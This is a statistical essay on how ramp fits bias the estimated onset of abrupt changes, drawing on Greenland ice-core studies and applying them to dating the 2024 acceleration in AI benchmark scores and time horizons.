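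The estimated onsets were mostly too early, but the main cause depended on the version of the ramp. For the version with flat sides, the main cause was the slope before the jump. The bias could exceed 10 years when the series had already been moving in the direction of the jump. The formula for creep gives a bias of similar size. If a slope covers 40% of the jump's height during the 400 years before the onset, the average old level is too low by 20% of the jump, and a 50-year ramp takes 10 years to rise by that amount. Without slopes, the flat version showed very little bias even with fairly high noise.

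The version with slopes on both sides handled such drifts better at low noise, but at high noise its onset estimates were up to 10 years too early, even when there was no slope before the jump. Its extra flexibility probably lets it fit slopes to random wiggles.

Whether the estimate was too early or too late could depend on the length of the ramp. At a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.2, the version with slopes dated the onset of a 10-year ramp about 10 years too early and the onset of a 100-year ramp about 8 years too late. Slattery and colleagues conclude that the bias ranges from about −15 to +5 years, but their own +8-year result falls slightly outside that range.

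The prior may explain part of this reversal. It peaks at a duration of about 50 years, so the fit tends to lengthen very short ramps and shorten very long ones. But the prior isn't the only cause, since the bias was even larger with a prior that made all onsets and durations equally likely.

The memory of the noise also mattered. Slattery and colleagues made 1,000 artificial series with weakly autocorrelated noise and 1,000 with strongly autocorrelated noise, both with one value per year. They then averaged each series over ten-year blocks and fitted it again. Slattery and colleagues give these average errors in years, with standard errors:

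| Noise | One value per year | Ten-year averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly autocorrelated | −3.1 ± 0.3 | −3.4 ± 0.3 |
| Strongly autocorrelated | −7.2 ± 0.5 | −7.0 ± 0.5 |

Using ten times as many values did not change the bias, although it made individual dates somewhat less uncertain. The strongly autocorrelated series had less noise than the others from year to year, but more after averaging over ten years, because averaging mostly cancels fast variations but not slow ones. Slow variations are also the kind that can be fitted as the start of a ramp.

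With plain least squares, the bias depended strongly on the slopes before and after the jump, but not significantly on the noise-to-signal ratio or the duration. The evidence that noise itself makes onset estimates too early therefore comes mainly from the Bayesian fit with slopes. For an analyst who uses least squares to fit a ramp with flat lines on either side, the first concern is gradual drift in scores before and after the jump.

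### A test that found no bias

An earlier test gave a different result. Capron, Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *The anatomy of past abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice*, fitted ramps with flat stretches before and after them to records from two ice cores. They also tried their method on 20 artificial ramps with autocorrelated noise and found no significant bias in the midpoint or the duration. If both are right on average, the onset must be too.

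Slattery and colleagues think the difference comes mostly from the slopes. The artificial ramps in the earlier test were probably flat before and after the jump, and Slattery and colleagues also found little bias when they used the flat-sided method on such ramps. The 50-year duration may also have happened to produce little bias, since the bias stays small at certain durations even when the noise increases.

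The earlier test was also small, with only 20 estimates. For real warmings, Capron and colleagues' 90% intervals for the onset averaged 71 years wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 years. If the onsets of the artificial ramps were about as uncertain, the average of the 20 estimates would have a standard error of nearly 5 years, and a bias of several years could easily go unnoticed.

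Rasmussen, who co-wrote the earlier paper, repeated the test with more artificial ramps while refereeing the later one. The average fitted duration was 51.9 years instead of 50, which he took to mean an onset about one year too early. The bias disappeared when he halved the noise and grew when he doubled it, though he warned that he had not thoroughly checked the result for doubled noise. His results are consistent with those of Slattery and colleagues, because both found little bias for flat ramps with moderate noise.

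Rasmussen thought the bias was partly an inherent limitation of noisy, autocorrelated data, and that it was unfair to blame only the method. Slattery and colleagues answered that more noise doesn't have to cause bias, since many statistical estimators stay right on average as they become less precise. They know of no unbiased method for this problem, but they can't rule one out. This matters less for benchmark jumps than for ice cores, because an AI evaluator can reduce much of the noise in a score with a larger test, while nobody can remove the natural variability from an ice-age climate.

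### What carries over to benchmarks

No published study seems to have measured onset bias on AI benchmark scores, but Ho and colleagues could do so with little extra work. They set the true date of each artificial acceleration, and their program fits a date for the bend. Averaging the difference between the fitted and true dates over many runs would give the onset bias.

Until someone does this, we can only argue from the mechanisms that the bias also affects benchmarks. The effect of creeping scores should carry over completely, because it comes from the shape of the ramp and not from anything specific to climate. The limit on negative durations applies to any ramp fit. It may matter more for benchmarks, since it is hard to tell how long a rise took when only one or two scores fall on it.

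The biases measured in years don't carry over to benchmarks. A bias of 7 years is 14% of a 50-year ramp, but that percentage can't be applied to a benchmark that took 10 months to rise, because the bias doesn't grow in proportion to the duration and can even change sign. The ten-year climate series also had 80 values each, while a benchmark may have ten. Slattery and colleagues only tested series that were flat or moved back towards the old level after the jump. Benchmark scores often keep rising after a jump, and these tests don't show how that affects the estimated onset.

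The finding that finer sampling doesn't help may not apply to every kind of additional data. In the climate test, the ten yearly values in a block shared most of the same slow variation, much as repeated runs of one AI model share the error from the choice of questions. Adding new questions reduces that error, and adding independently trained models also helps, because their individual strengths and weaknesses partly average out in the fit.

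The threshold rule shows how much a larger test can help, and where the benefit ends. These are the chances of a false start among ten models with an average true score of 10% and a threshold of 16%:

| Questions in the test | All models equally good | True scores vary by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 39% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.3% |

In the last column, the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A larger test can't remove this variation, because some models really are a little better than the trend.

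The analyst's choice of scale also affects the bias. In Slattery and colleagues' artificial series, noise before the jump affected the onset bias much more than noise after it. If the true score on a 100-question benchmark jumps from 10% to 30%, the standard error is 3 percentage points before the jump and 4.6 after it, but in log-odds it is 0.33 before and 0.22 after. Converting to log-odds therefore raises the noise before the jump from 0.15 to 0.25 of the jump's height. Log-odds are still better for removing the distortion near 0% and 100%, but the fit should give noisy low scores less weight, and the analyst should check whether the onset moves when the scale changes.

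If a series creeps upwards before a recent jump, the best guess is that the estimated onset is too early. For a flat series with a large, clear jump and a plain least-squares fit, the evidence gives little reason to expect an error in either direction.

### Correcting a date by simulation

An analyst can estimate the bias for a particular benchmark instead of relying on the estimate from ice cores. They first fit the ramp to the real scores and record its onset, duration, height and slopes, and the size and memory of the noise. They then generate perhaps a thousand artificial series with these properties and a known onset, and fit each one the same way. The average error in the fitted onsets is the estimated bias, and subtracting it from the onset fitted to the real scores gives a corrected date. If the real scores give an onset of month 14 and the fits to the artificial series put the onset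 2 months early on average, the corrected onset is month 16.

As in the simulations that test for a change, the program has to copy the real release dates, test sizes and groups of related models. It also has to repeat every choice the analyst made, such as picking a ramp over a step after looking at the scores. It should discard any artificial series that fails the test for a change, because the analyst would not have dated it. Some series pass partly because chance made the jump look clearer, so the onset errors in series that pass may differ from those in series that fail.

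Slattery and colleagues made this kind of correction using 1,000 artificial series for each climate variable. For precipitation, the estimated bias depended on what they assumed about the noise. Precipitation in the climate model varied much more before the warmings than after them. Slattery and colleagues estimated a bias of −6.0 years when they used the same amount of noise throughout, and −8.9 years when they used separate amounts before and after. The standard errors were only 0.5 and 0.6 years, so they did not reflect the 3-year difference between the estimates. More simulations would have reduced the standard errors further without showing which assumption was right.

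The biggest problem with the correction is that it is circular. The bias depends on how long the rise really took, but the bias also distorts the fitted duration, because an onset that is too early makes the ramp too long. If the program uses this inflated duration to generate its artificial series, it may estimate a bias that is too small or in the wrong direction.

An invented example shows what this does to the result. The fit to the real scores puts the onset at month 14 and says that the rise lasted 11 months. The analyst runs the simulation for three possible true durations:

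| True duration in the simulation | Average fitted duration | Average onset error | Corrected onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 months | −3.5 months | month 17.5 |
| 8 months | 11 months | −2 months | month 16 |
| 12 months | 13 months | −0.5 months | month 14.5 |

A true duration of 8 months reproduces the fitted duration best. But if fitted durations scatter by 4 months from one artificial series to the next, the other two true durations are also plausible. Simulating with the fitted 11 months would give a correction of a little under one month. Repeating the procedure with the corrected duration doesn't show which true duration is right, because the scores fit all three.

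Slattery and colleagues saw no way to avoid this circularity, so they assumed a duration of 50 years for every variable, based on earlier estimates from two ice cores. They call this a guess. A benchmark analyst might make a better guess using saved checkpoints or similar tests with more releases, but a duration measured in training steps doesn't convert directly to calendar months.

Using average values for the other settings causes another error. Suppose the bias is −1 month at a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1, −3 months at 0.2 and −9 months at 0.3. If half of the jumps have a ratio of 0.1 and half have 0.3, their average bias is −5 months, but a simulation with the average ratio of 0.2 gives −3 months. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own correction. When they used the full range of values instead, the estimated bias became too uncertain to be meaningful.

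Correcting a date for bias can make it less accurate. If the true bias is −2 months and the estimate of it has a standard error of 3 months, subtracting the estimate replaces a squared error of 4 with one that averages 9. Both figures exclude the random error in the date itself. Subtracting the estimated bias is reasonable only if it is clearly larger than its uncertainty, including uncertainty about the assumptions.

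### What to report when the correction fails

If the corrected dates disagree, the analyst can report the fitted onset with the range of corrected dates. In the invented example, the fitted onset is month 14 and the corrected onsets run from month 14.5 to month 17.5. If random error adds 5 months either way, the full range is month 9.5 to month 22.5. This range extends further after the fitted date than before it, which is appropriate when the fitted date is probably too early.

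The midpoint is often a safer estimate than the onset. In the eight-release series, raising release 4 by 4 points moved the onset one release earlier and the end one release later, which left the midpoint at release 5. Other errors that stretch a ramp at both ends cancel in the same way. But lowering release 5 by 5 points moved the midpoint by half a release. The midpoint also doesn't show whether a rise had already begun when a new training method appeared.

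Another option is to report what the scores show without fitting a ramp. The eight-release series was still near its old level at release 4 and clearly above it at release 5, so the rise became visible in the four months between those releases. The analyst should add that it could have started slightly earlier.

The climate research doesn't provide a fixed safety margin, which would be simpler to use. Slattery and colleagues (2024) wrote in a conference abstract that lags of less than 20 years cannot be reliably detected. They removed the number from the paper after a referee questioned it, accepting that they didn't have enough support for it. A margin for benchmarks would have to come from simulations of the particular series and be reported with the assumptions behind it. For example, if those simulations are consistent with any onset between month 9.5 and month 22.5, a training method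 that appeared in month 18 could still have started the rise, but one that appeared in month 24 very probably did not.

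## A worked case: the acceleration of 2024

The best AI models seem to have started improving faster in 2024, and several analysts have tried to date the change. Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on real models as well as artificial ones. The text of their paper dates the change to April 2024, but a figure caption gives March. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the change and 0.689 after it. They give the ratio as 1.95, just below the detector's threshold of 2, so it did not report an acceleration. Given the detector's false-alarm rate, a positive result would have been weak evidence anyway.

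A second analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the same scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 index points. The two slopes therefore correspond to about 8.4 and 16.4 index points a year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extended the index back to December 2021 and selected the 17 models that had set a record. It then fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The two lines had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, and also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled series. This is only fairly good evidence of a change, because BIC penalises the search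 for a date too little in a series this short.

The date is much less certain than the change, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The agreement with Ho and colleagues doesn't narrow this interval, because both analyses fitted joined lines to largely the same benchmark results.

### Refitting the records

Repeating the fit on the 17 record-holders in Epoch AI's table gives the same slopes and puts the bend at 9 April, when GPT-4 Turbo was released. The table also probably contains a dating error. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024, but in a later Epoch AI table the May version scores only 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. The earlier fit therefore seems to have used the September version's score for May, making spring progress look faster than it was.

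Without that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June instead, and the best-fitting bend moves to 13 May, the day GPT-4o came out. The squared error is 140.6 with the bend there and 141.3 with it back on 9 April, so the scores hardly distinguish between the two dates.

Three older models, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for about three quarters of that squared error. The record rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, which is about 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point over the next eleven and a half months, until Claude 3 Opus. A model with a single bend has to average the fast period and the pause into a steady 8 points a year before the bend. Part of the acceleration in early 2024 may therefore be the end of a pause, as other companies caught up with GPT-4. But the early scores are too uncertain to establish this. The interval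 for GPT-4, for example, runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers train such models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models are probably why a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress. But the fitted bend falls about five months before the o1 release, and even the 90% interval for the bend's date ends three weeks before it.

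The requirement that the two lines join can produce exactly this result. Suppose capability follows a line with slope $a$ until time $T$, when it jumps by $J$ and continues with a steeper slope $b$. If $y_0$ is the level just before the jump, the two lines are

$$y=y_0+a(t-T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=y_0+J+b(t-T)$$

Setting them equal gives

$$t=T-\frac{J}{b-a}$$

The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one at a date before the jump. A fit that doesn't allow jumps tends to put the bend between that date and the jump.

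Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on the index in June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.8 twelve weeks later. The old trend of 8 points a year would have added 1.8 points in that time, which leaves a jump of roughly 4 points. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, the old and new trend lines meet 4/7 of a year, or about seven months, before September.

This calculation is illustrative and rests on two models. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3. At the lower end, the jump would be 0.4 points and the lines would meet less than a month early. At the upper end, they would meet more than a year early.

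Least squares usually puts the bend after the meeting point, because models released between that point and the jump still lie on the old line. With evenly spaced, noise-free scores for two years on either side of a 4-point jump, the best joined fit bends a little over four months before the jump. A jump on 12 September would appear as a bend in early May. Epoch AI's date of 8 April and the corrected date of 13 May are both close to that, so neither is good evidence that anything changed in spring.

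The newer table from Epoch AI, with scores as of 1 September 2026, allows a more direct comparison. It contains 18 models that held the overall record, beginning with GPT-4. Three fits to these models give:

| Fit | Squared error | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 167 | none |
| Two lines that must join | 31 | anywhere from March 2023 to February 2024 |
| Two separate lines, divided at the first reasoning models | 19 | between June and September 2024 |

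The joined fit can't determine a date because only GPT-4 comes before the bend, and a line through a single score can have any slope. The separate lines fit better, and their BIC is still better by about 5.6 if their dividing date counts as an extra coefficient. In the longer series that starts in 2021, the same comparison is inconclusive because the scatter among the older models' scores is as large as the jump.

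### Comparing curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the reasoning-model explanation more broadly by comparing eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The first three curves were a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a curve with at most one bend. The other five sped up smoothly, some slightly and one so fast that it reached infinity at a finite date.

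The comparison used time-ordered cross-validation in which each fit had to predict all later models, not just the next one. Forecasts for the index began in June 2024. The analysts decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They repeated the test with different selections of models, such as only record-holders or only the main releases of three large companies. To check how stable the ranking was, they dropped one model or a tenth of the days at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

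Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so the comparison gives much stronger evidence against a constant rate than for any particular date.

Even if reasoning was not the cause, the separate lines may have won for two other reasons. First, they were the only candidate that allowed a jump, since the curve with a bend had to be continuous. A fairer test would include a curve that jumps at an unknown date, regardless of model type. Second, the separate lines take into account whether each model is a reasoning model, which an analyst knows before seeing its score, and the other curves do not. In December 2024, for example, o1 scored 142.7 on the index,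 while the best non-reasoning model that month scored 135.2. Two lines can match both scores, but a curve based only on dates has to miss at least one.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the label covers several changes that came within a few months. Companies trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them use more computation when answering. The better forecasts can't separate the effects of these changes. For instance, if the extra computation produced most of the jump, giving older models a comparable budget would remove part of it.

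The scores of non-reasoning models are the best evidence that something changed before September 2024. Epoch AI fits a line of 6 points a year to the non-reasoning record-holders and one of 14 points a year to the reasoning ones. The lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024 and meet about seven months earlier. But the non-reasoning models don't follow their line well. Their record rose by only 0.3 points from March 2023 to February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to February 2025. A line fitted only to the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 10.8 points a year, which is closer to 14 than to 6.

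On these numbers, the non-reasoning frontier sped up in early 2024, and reasoning models then added a jump of about 5 points. The main weakness of this account is that it depends on GPT-4's first score. The March 2023 version scores 126.2, but a version released that June scores 121.9. If the first score is about 4 points too high, most of the pause disappears, and so does much of the early acceleration. The contrast is also exaggerated because the second line's starting point, Claude 3 Opus, was chosen after seeing where the scores begin to rise.

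Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast them best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark may not reward the skills that companies have recently trained most, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The scores also begin only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, so the acceleration may have been smaller in other fields.

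### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizon at a success rate of 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three doubling times for this horizon, depending on where the fit starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full series, from 2019 | about 196 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

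Apart from noise, growth at a constant rate would give the same doubling time from any starting date. The table therefore suggests that growth accelerated, but it doesn't show when. If the growth rate jumped at the start of 2024 and then stayed constant, fits with later starting dates would also give about 89 days, whereas if growth was speeding up gradually, the doubling time would keep falling. These two cases would be hard to tell apart because later starting dates leave few models to fit.

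In March 2026, METR corrected its method, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Taking a third of a doubling off the end would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days, so the correction is far too small to explain the difference between 89 and 196 days.

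Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the time horizons and found a bend in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. The same method put the bend in the index six months earlier. The difference may be because growth in the record horizon slowed after GPT-4 and sped up only from o1-preview. In the published data, the record doubled about every 200 days from an OpenAI model dated May 2020 to GPT-4, about every 270 days from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and about every 125 days from o1-preview to GPT-5.

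o1-preview shows no jump in these data. Its horizon was 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, which is roughly the increase the old trend predicts for twelve weeks. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes less than six weeks after o1-preview. These estimates have wide, overlapping intervals, but if $J$ is close to zero, the formula predicts almost no displacement, so the bend should be close to the true date of the change. October is only a month after the first reasoning models.

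Time horizons therefore support the view that the growth rate changed in autumn 2024, but give little support for a change in spring. They also suggest that the jump in the index came mainly from questions where reasoning helped immediately, such as hard mathematics problems, while gains on long tasks took longer.

### The rival S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* offers a different explanation of the same horizons. Besides its model with separate curves for base models and reasoning, the paper fits a single S-curve to METR's record-holders up to November 2025. On this curve, growth would have started to slow after the inflection point on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The errors are measured on the horizons rather than their logarithms, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the comparison.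 As the paper acknowledges, METR's curve was fitted to minimise a different error. Also, neither curve was tested on new models.

Later results provided a better test of the single S-curve, which it failed within a year. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The record horizon was 91 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection point in June should level off between about 180 and 270 minutes. According to Globaia, METR's measurements reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable, but the true horizon would have to be about a quarter of the measured one to fit under the predicted ceiling.

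The failure doesn't refute the paper's more complicated model, in which overall capability is

$$\gamma_1\times\text{base}\times(1+\gamma_2\times\text{reasoning})$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The first reasoning models gain an extra factor that no earlier model had, so this model also contains a jump in September 2024. It puts the inflection point of reasoning at 6 June 2026, and a plateau after that date would take time to appear in the scores. The paper presents its forecast as a plausible alternative and concedes that continued exponential growth is plausible too. As an account of 2024, it agrees with the separate lines that the new growth came from reasoning models.

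### Which account later scores favour

If growth had been accelerating gradually since 2024, it should have been noticeably faster by 2026. The index shows little sign of this. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the record rose by 13.4 points in eleven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. Both rates are close to 15 points a year. The straight line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts 165.3 for the start of September, almost exactly Astra's score.

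This counts against curves that keep speeding up, but not against a gradual change that was over by the end of 2024. Such a change could have started in spring, when companies may have begun using more reinforcement learning, and ended with the spread of reasoning models. The index has five records between February and September 2024, too few to distinguish a smooth transition over those months from a small bend followed by a jump.

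The best-supported explanation is that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. This explains the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, the October bend in time horizons, and why a joined fit to the index gives a date in April or May. A separate acceleration in early 2024 is possible, but the evidence for it from non-reasoning models depends heavily on one uncertain score. A forecaster who needs a start date for the faster trend should use September 2024 and check whether any date from February to October would change the conclusion.

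Epoch AI announced in *Our latest work* in November 2026 that the index now uses a Bayesian model, which is meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. All the index scores and slopes used here come from the earlier method, so these estimates could change. An analyst should repeat the fits on the new scores, especially because the results depend heavily on the uncertainty in GPT-4's score.

There may also have been a second acceleration. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so it isn't directly comparable with the public frontier series. If the public series also speeds up, a model with only one bend will no longer be suitable for dating the 2024 change, because the bend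 would have to account for both accelerations and could move well past September 2024. An analyst could avoid this by ending the series before the second acceleration or by fitting two bends.

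## Testing whether one capability rose before another

Suppose an analyst dates the onsets of two series, A and B, and subtracts one from the other. If the true onsets are $t_A$ and $t_B$ and the onset biases are $b_A$ and $b_B$, the estimated lag is on average

$$(t_A-t_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

The bias of the lag is therefore $b_A-b_B$, the difference between the two onset biases, and it disappears only if they are equal.

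The biases are likely to be similar when the two series have similar noise, similar slopes before and after the jump, and rises of similar length. Comparing two large exams is therefore safer than comparing a large exam with a 50-question coding test.

Averaging over more events makes a bias more dangerous. Suppose that two capabilities always start to rise together, that the lag has a bias of −3 months, and that a single lag has a random error of 6 months. An analyst averages several lags and tests at the 5% level whether the average differs from zero:

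| Lags averaged | Standard error | Chance of a false order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 8% |
| 4 | 3 months | 17% |
| 16 | 1.5 months | 52% |
| 64 | 0.75 months | 98% |

Without the bias, the chance would be 5% in every row.

### The ice-core dispute

Climate scientists have argued about which of several measures in Greenland ice changed first at abrupt warmings. The ice contains calcium from desert dust, sodium from sea salt, and oxygen isotopes that reflect temperature, and the thickness of each yearly layer reflects snowfall. Erhardt and colleagues interpreted calcium as a sign of atmospheric circulation and sodium as a sign of sea ice. If one measure regularly changed first, that would be a clue to what set off the warmings. All four measures come from the same ice, so their order doesn't depend on matching the dates of different records.

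They found that calcium started to fall 7 years before sodium in the NGRIP ice core (90% interval: 1 to 13 years) and 8 years before sodium in a second core, NEEM. Snowfall also started to change about 7 years before sodium. They concluded that a collapse of the sea ice may not have been the first trigger.

Few individual warmings showed a clear lead, so the result depends on how Erhardt and colleagues combined them. They multiplied the probability distributions of the lags, which is appropriate only if every warming had nearly the same lag. Suppose one event gives a lag of −20 years and another +10, each with an error of 5 years. Multiplying the two distributions gives −5 years with an error of 3.5, although neither event is compatible with −5. If the true lags differ between events, the average is still −5, but its standard error is 15 years.

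Capron and colleagues extended the analysis to warmings as far back as 120,000 years ago. According to Slattery and colleagues, Capron's group suggested that any order might be impossible to detect, because the parts of the climate system are closely coupled and the warmings differ so much.

Later the same year, Riechers and Boers (2021), in *Significance of uncertain phasing between the onsets of stadial–interstadial transitions*, reanalysed the data of Erhardt and colleagues. They treated the lags of the 16 or 20 usable warmings as a sample from a larger population and asked whether the average lag in that population could be zero or have the opposite sign. To account for the dating uncertainty, they drew a possible lag for each warming from its probability distribution, tested the whole set, and repeated this many times. This gave a range of p-values for each comparison, where a p-value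 is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no real lag.

Riechers and Boers ran three tests on five comparisons. When they carried the dating uncertainty through the tests, the average p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.23, and none of the comparisons was significant. When they used only the average lag of each warming, the p-values fell to between 0.01 and 0.04, and all the comparisons were significant.

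Erhardt and colleagues preferred the larger p-values, but their procedure probably counts the dating error twice. Dating errors already make the average lags scatter from one warming to the next, and a test on those averages accounts for that scatter. Drawing again from each probability distribution adds the same kind of error a second time. For example, suppose 16 lags average −10 years and scatter by 20 years, and dating errors alone would make them scatter by 15. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.03, but redrawing the lags raises the average p-value to about 0.09. So random error alone may not explain the order they found. But neither test can distinguish a real lag from a bias, because a bias shifts every lag in the same direction.

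### Measuring the bias of each series

The simulations that Slattery and colleagues used to correct their dates also give an onset bias for each measure in the NGRIP core. Subtracting the bias for calcium gives the lag that each measure would appear to have, relative to calcium, if both had started together:

| Measure | Onset bias, flat sides | Onset bias, with slopes | False lag, flat sides | False lag, with slopes |
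|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | −9.7 years | −4.8 years | – | – |
| Layer thickness | −9.2 years | −6.0 years | +0.5 years | −1.2 years |
| Oxygen isotopes | −7.6 years | −10.2 years | +2.1 years | −5.4 years |
| Sodium | −6.8 years | −9.4 years | +2.9 years | −4.6 years |

Fitting a ramp with flat sides makes oxygen isotopes appear to shift 2.1 years after calcium, while fitting one with sloping sides makes them appear to shift 5.4 years before it. Anyone who reports an order should therefore fit both versions and check whether the order reverses.

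Erhardt and colleagues used the flat-sided ramp, so the bias explains about 3 of the 7 years by which calcium led sodium. The remaining 4 years are well within the original margin of error, so the data are compatible with a small real lead or with none. Slattery and colleagues used the sloped ramp, and after they corrected for bias, all three lags relative to calcium were also consistent with zero.

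Agreement between the two ice cores doesn't rule out bias in the lags, because the same method applied to the same substances would probably produce a similar bias in both. Erhardt and colleagues also checked whether the lags varied with the signal-to-noise ratio and found no systematic connection. But when a fit assumes flat levels on either side of a jump, the main cause of bias is the slope before the jump, which this check doesn't cover.

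Their best remaining evidence comes from the midpoints of the transitions. In NGRIP, calcium reached its midpoint 9 years before sodium, with a 90% interval of 7 to 12 years. Riechers and Boers tested only onsets, and the biases in the table are also for onsets. But the midpoint result still assumes the same lag for every warming, and a substance that changes quickly can reach its midpoint first even if it started changing later.

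### An 18-year lead in a climate model

The effect of unequal biases is clearer in a computer simulation of the ice-age climate, which produced 19 abrupt warmings. Slattery and colleagues dated the onset of each warming in temperature, precipitation, sea ice and two measures of circulation. The onset biases for sea ice and temperature were −0.8 and −1.0 years, which almost cancel when the two onsets are compared. The bias for the noisier precipitation series was −8.9 years.

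Before correction, precipitation appeared to lead temperature by 18 years. The difference between the biases accounts for 7.9 of those years, leaving a lead of about 10 years, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 16.5. Yet the test gave a p-value of 0.078, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The p-value is surprisingly high for an interval that excludes zero. Slattery and colleagues simulated 19 pairs of series with simultaneous onsets, fitted them, drew one lag from each fitted probability distribution, and averaged the 19 lags. They repeated this 100,000 times and compared the results with averages drawn in the same way from the 19 warmings. Noise in the simulated series already shifts the fitted dates, so drawing from the fitted distributions adds the dating error twice more, once for the simulated series and once for the warmings. A rough calculation that counts the error three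 times gives a p-value of 0.07, close to the published one, while counting it once gives about 0.002.

The smaller number doesn't prove that precipitation changed first, because it excludes real differences between the warmings and is valid only if the bias correction is exact. The order is doubtful mainly because nobody knows the bias accurately enough. If the bias for precipitation were −15 years, the largest in the range Slattery and colleagues give, the lead would shrink to 4 years.

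### False orders from difficulty and steepness

Benchmarks can show a false order even without noise. Suppose the single latent capability in Ho and colleagues' model grows steadily by 0.55 units a year. No skill then rises before another, but benchmarks that differ in difficulty or steepness still rise at different times.

A difference in difficulty delays the whole curve. If two benchmarks are equally steep and one is 0.2 units more difficult, it passes every score later by

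$$\frac{0.2}{0.55}\times12\approx4.4\text{ months}$$

A difference in steepness changes the order from one score to another. Suppose two benchmarks are equally difficult, but one has a steepness of 5 and the other 2.5. These are the months in which they pass various scores, counted from the month in which both pass 50%:

| Score | Steepness 5 | Steepness 2.5 | Lag of the flatter benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
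| 10% | −9.6 | −19.2 | −9.6 |
| 25% | −4.8 | −9.6 | −4.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +9.6 | +4.8 |
| 90% | +9.6 | +19.2 | +9.6 |

If an analyst dates the rise by the first score above 10%, the flatter benchmark leads by almost ten months, but it trails by as much if the threshold is 90%. Even if the flatter benchmark is also 0.2 units more difficult, it passes 10% about five months before the other. Checking several thresholds helps reveal the effect of steepness, but not a difference in difficulty, which shifts the crossing dates equally at every threshold.

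The choice of models matters too. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is equivalent to about 4.4 months of progress. If one benchmark's scores come mainly from the leading company and another's come mainly from a company 0.2 units behind, the second will seem to lag by that much.

Specialisation, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's strength in coding, can also make one capability seem to rise before another. In the same data, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted in coding, while Gemini models did better than predicted at working out where photographs were taken. If Google released a model in March and Anthropic released one in August, the record for photographs could jump five months before the record for coding only because of the companies' release schedules.

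### Comparing two scores without dates

One way to avoid these problems is to plot the two scores against each other, with one point for each model. If a single capability determines both scores, their log-odds lie on a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{s_A}{1-s_A}=\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B}\ln\frac{s_B}{1-s_B}+\alpha_A(D_B-D_A)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\alpha$ the steepness and $D$ the difficulty of each benchmark. The equation doesn't contain time, so it holds whether capability grows steadily or in jumps. Differences in difficulty and steepness change only the position and slope of the line.

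If one skill really rises first, the points won't all lie near the line. Suppose six successive models score 10, 11, 21, 30, 31 and 29% in mathematics and 10, 9, 10, 11, 20 and 31% in coding. Between the second and fourth models, the log-odds rise by 1.2 in mathematics and by 0.2 in coding. Between the fourth and sixth, they stay about the same in mathematics and rise by 1.3 in coding. A single capability can't raise one score and then the other in this way.

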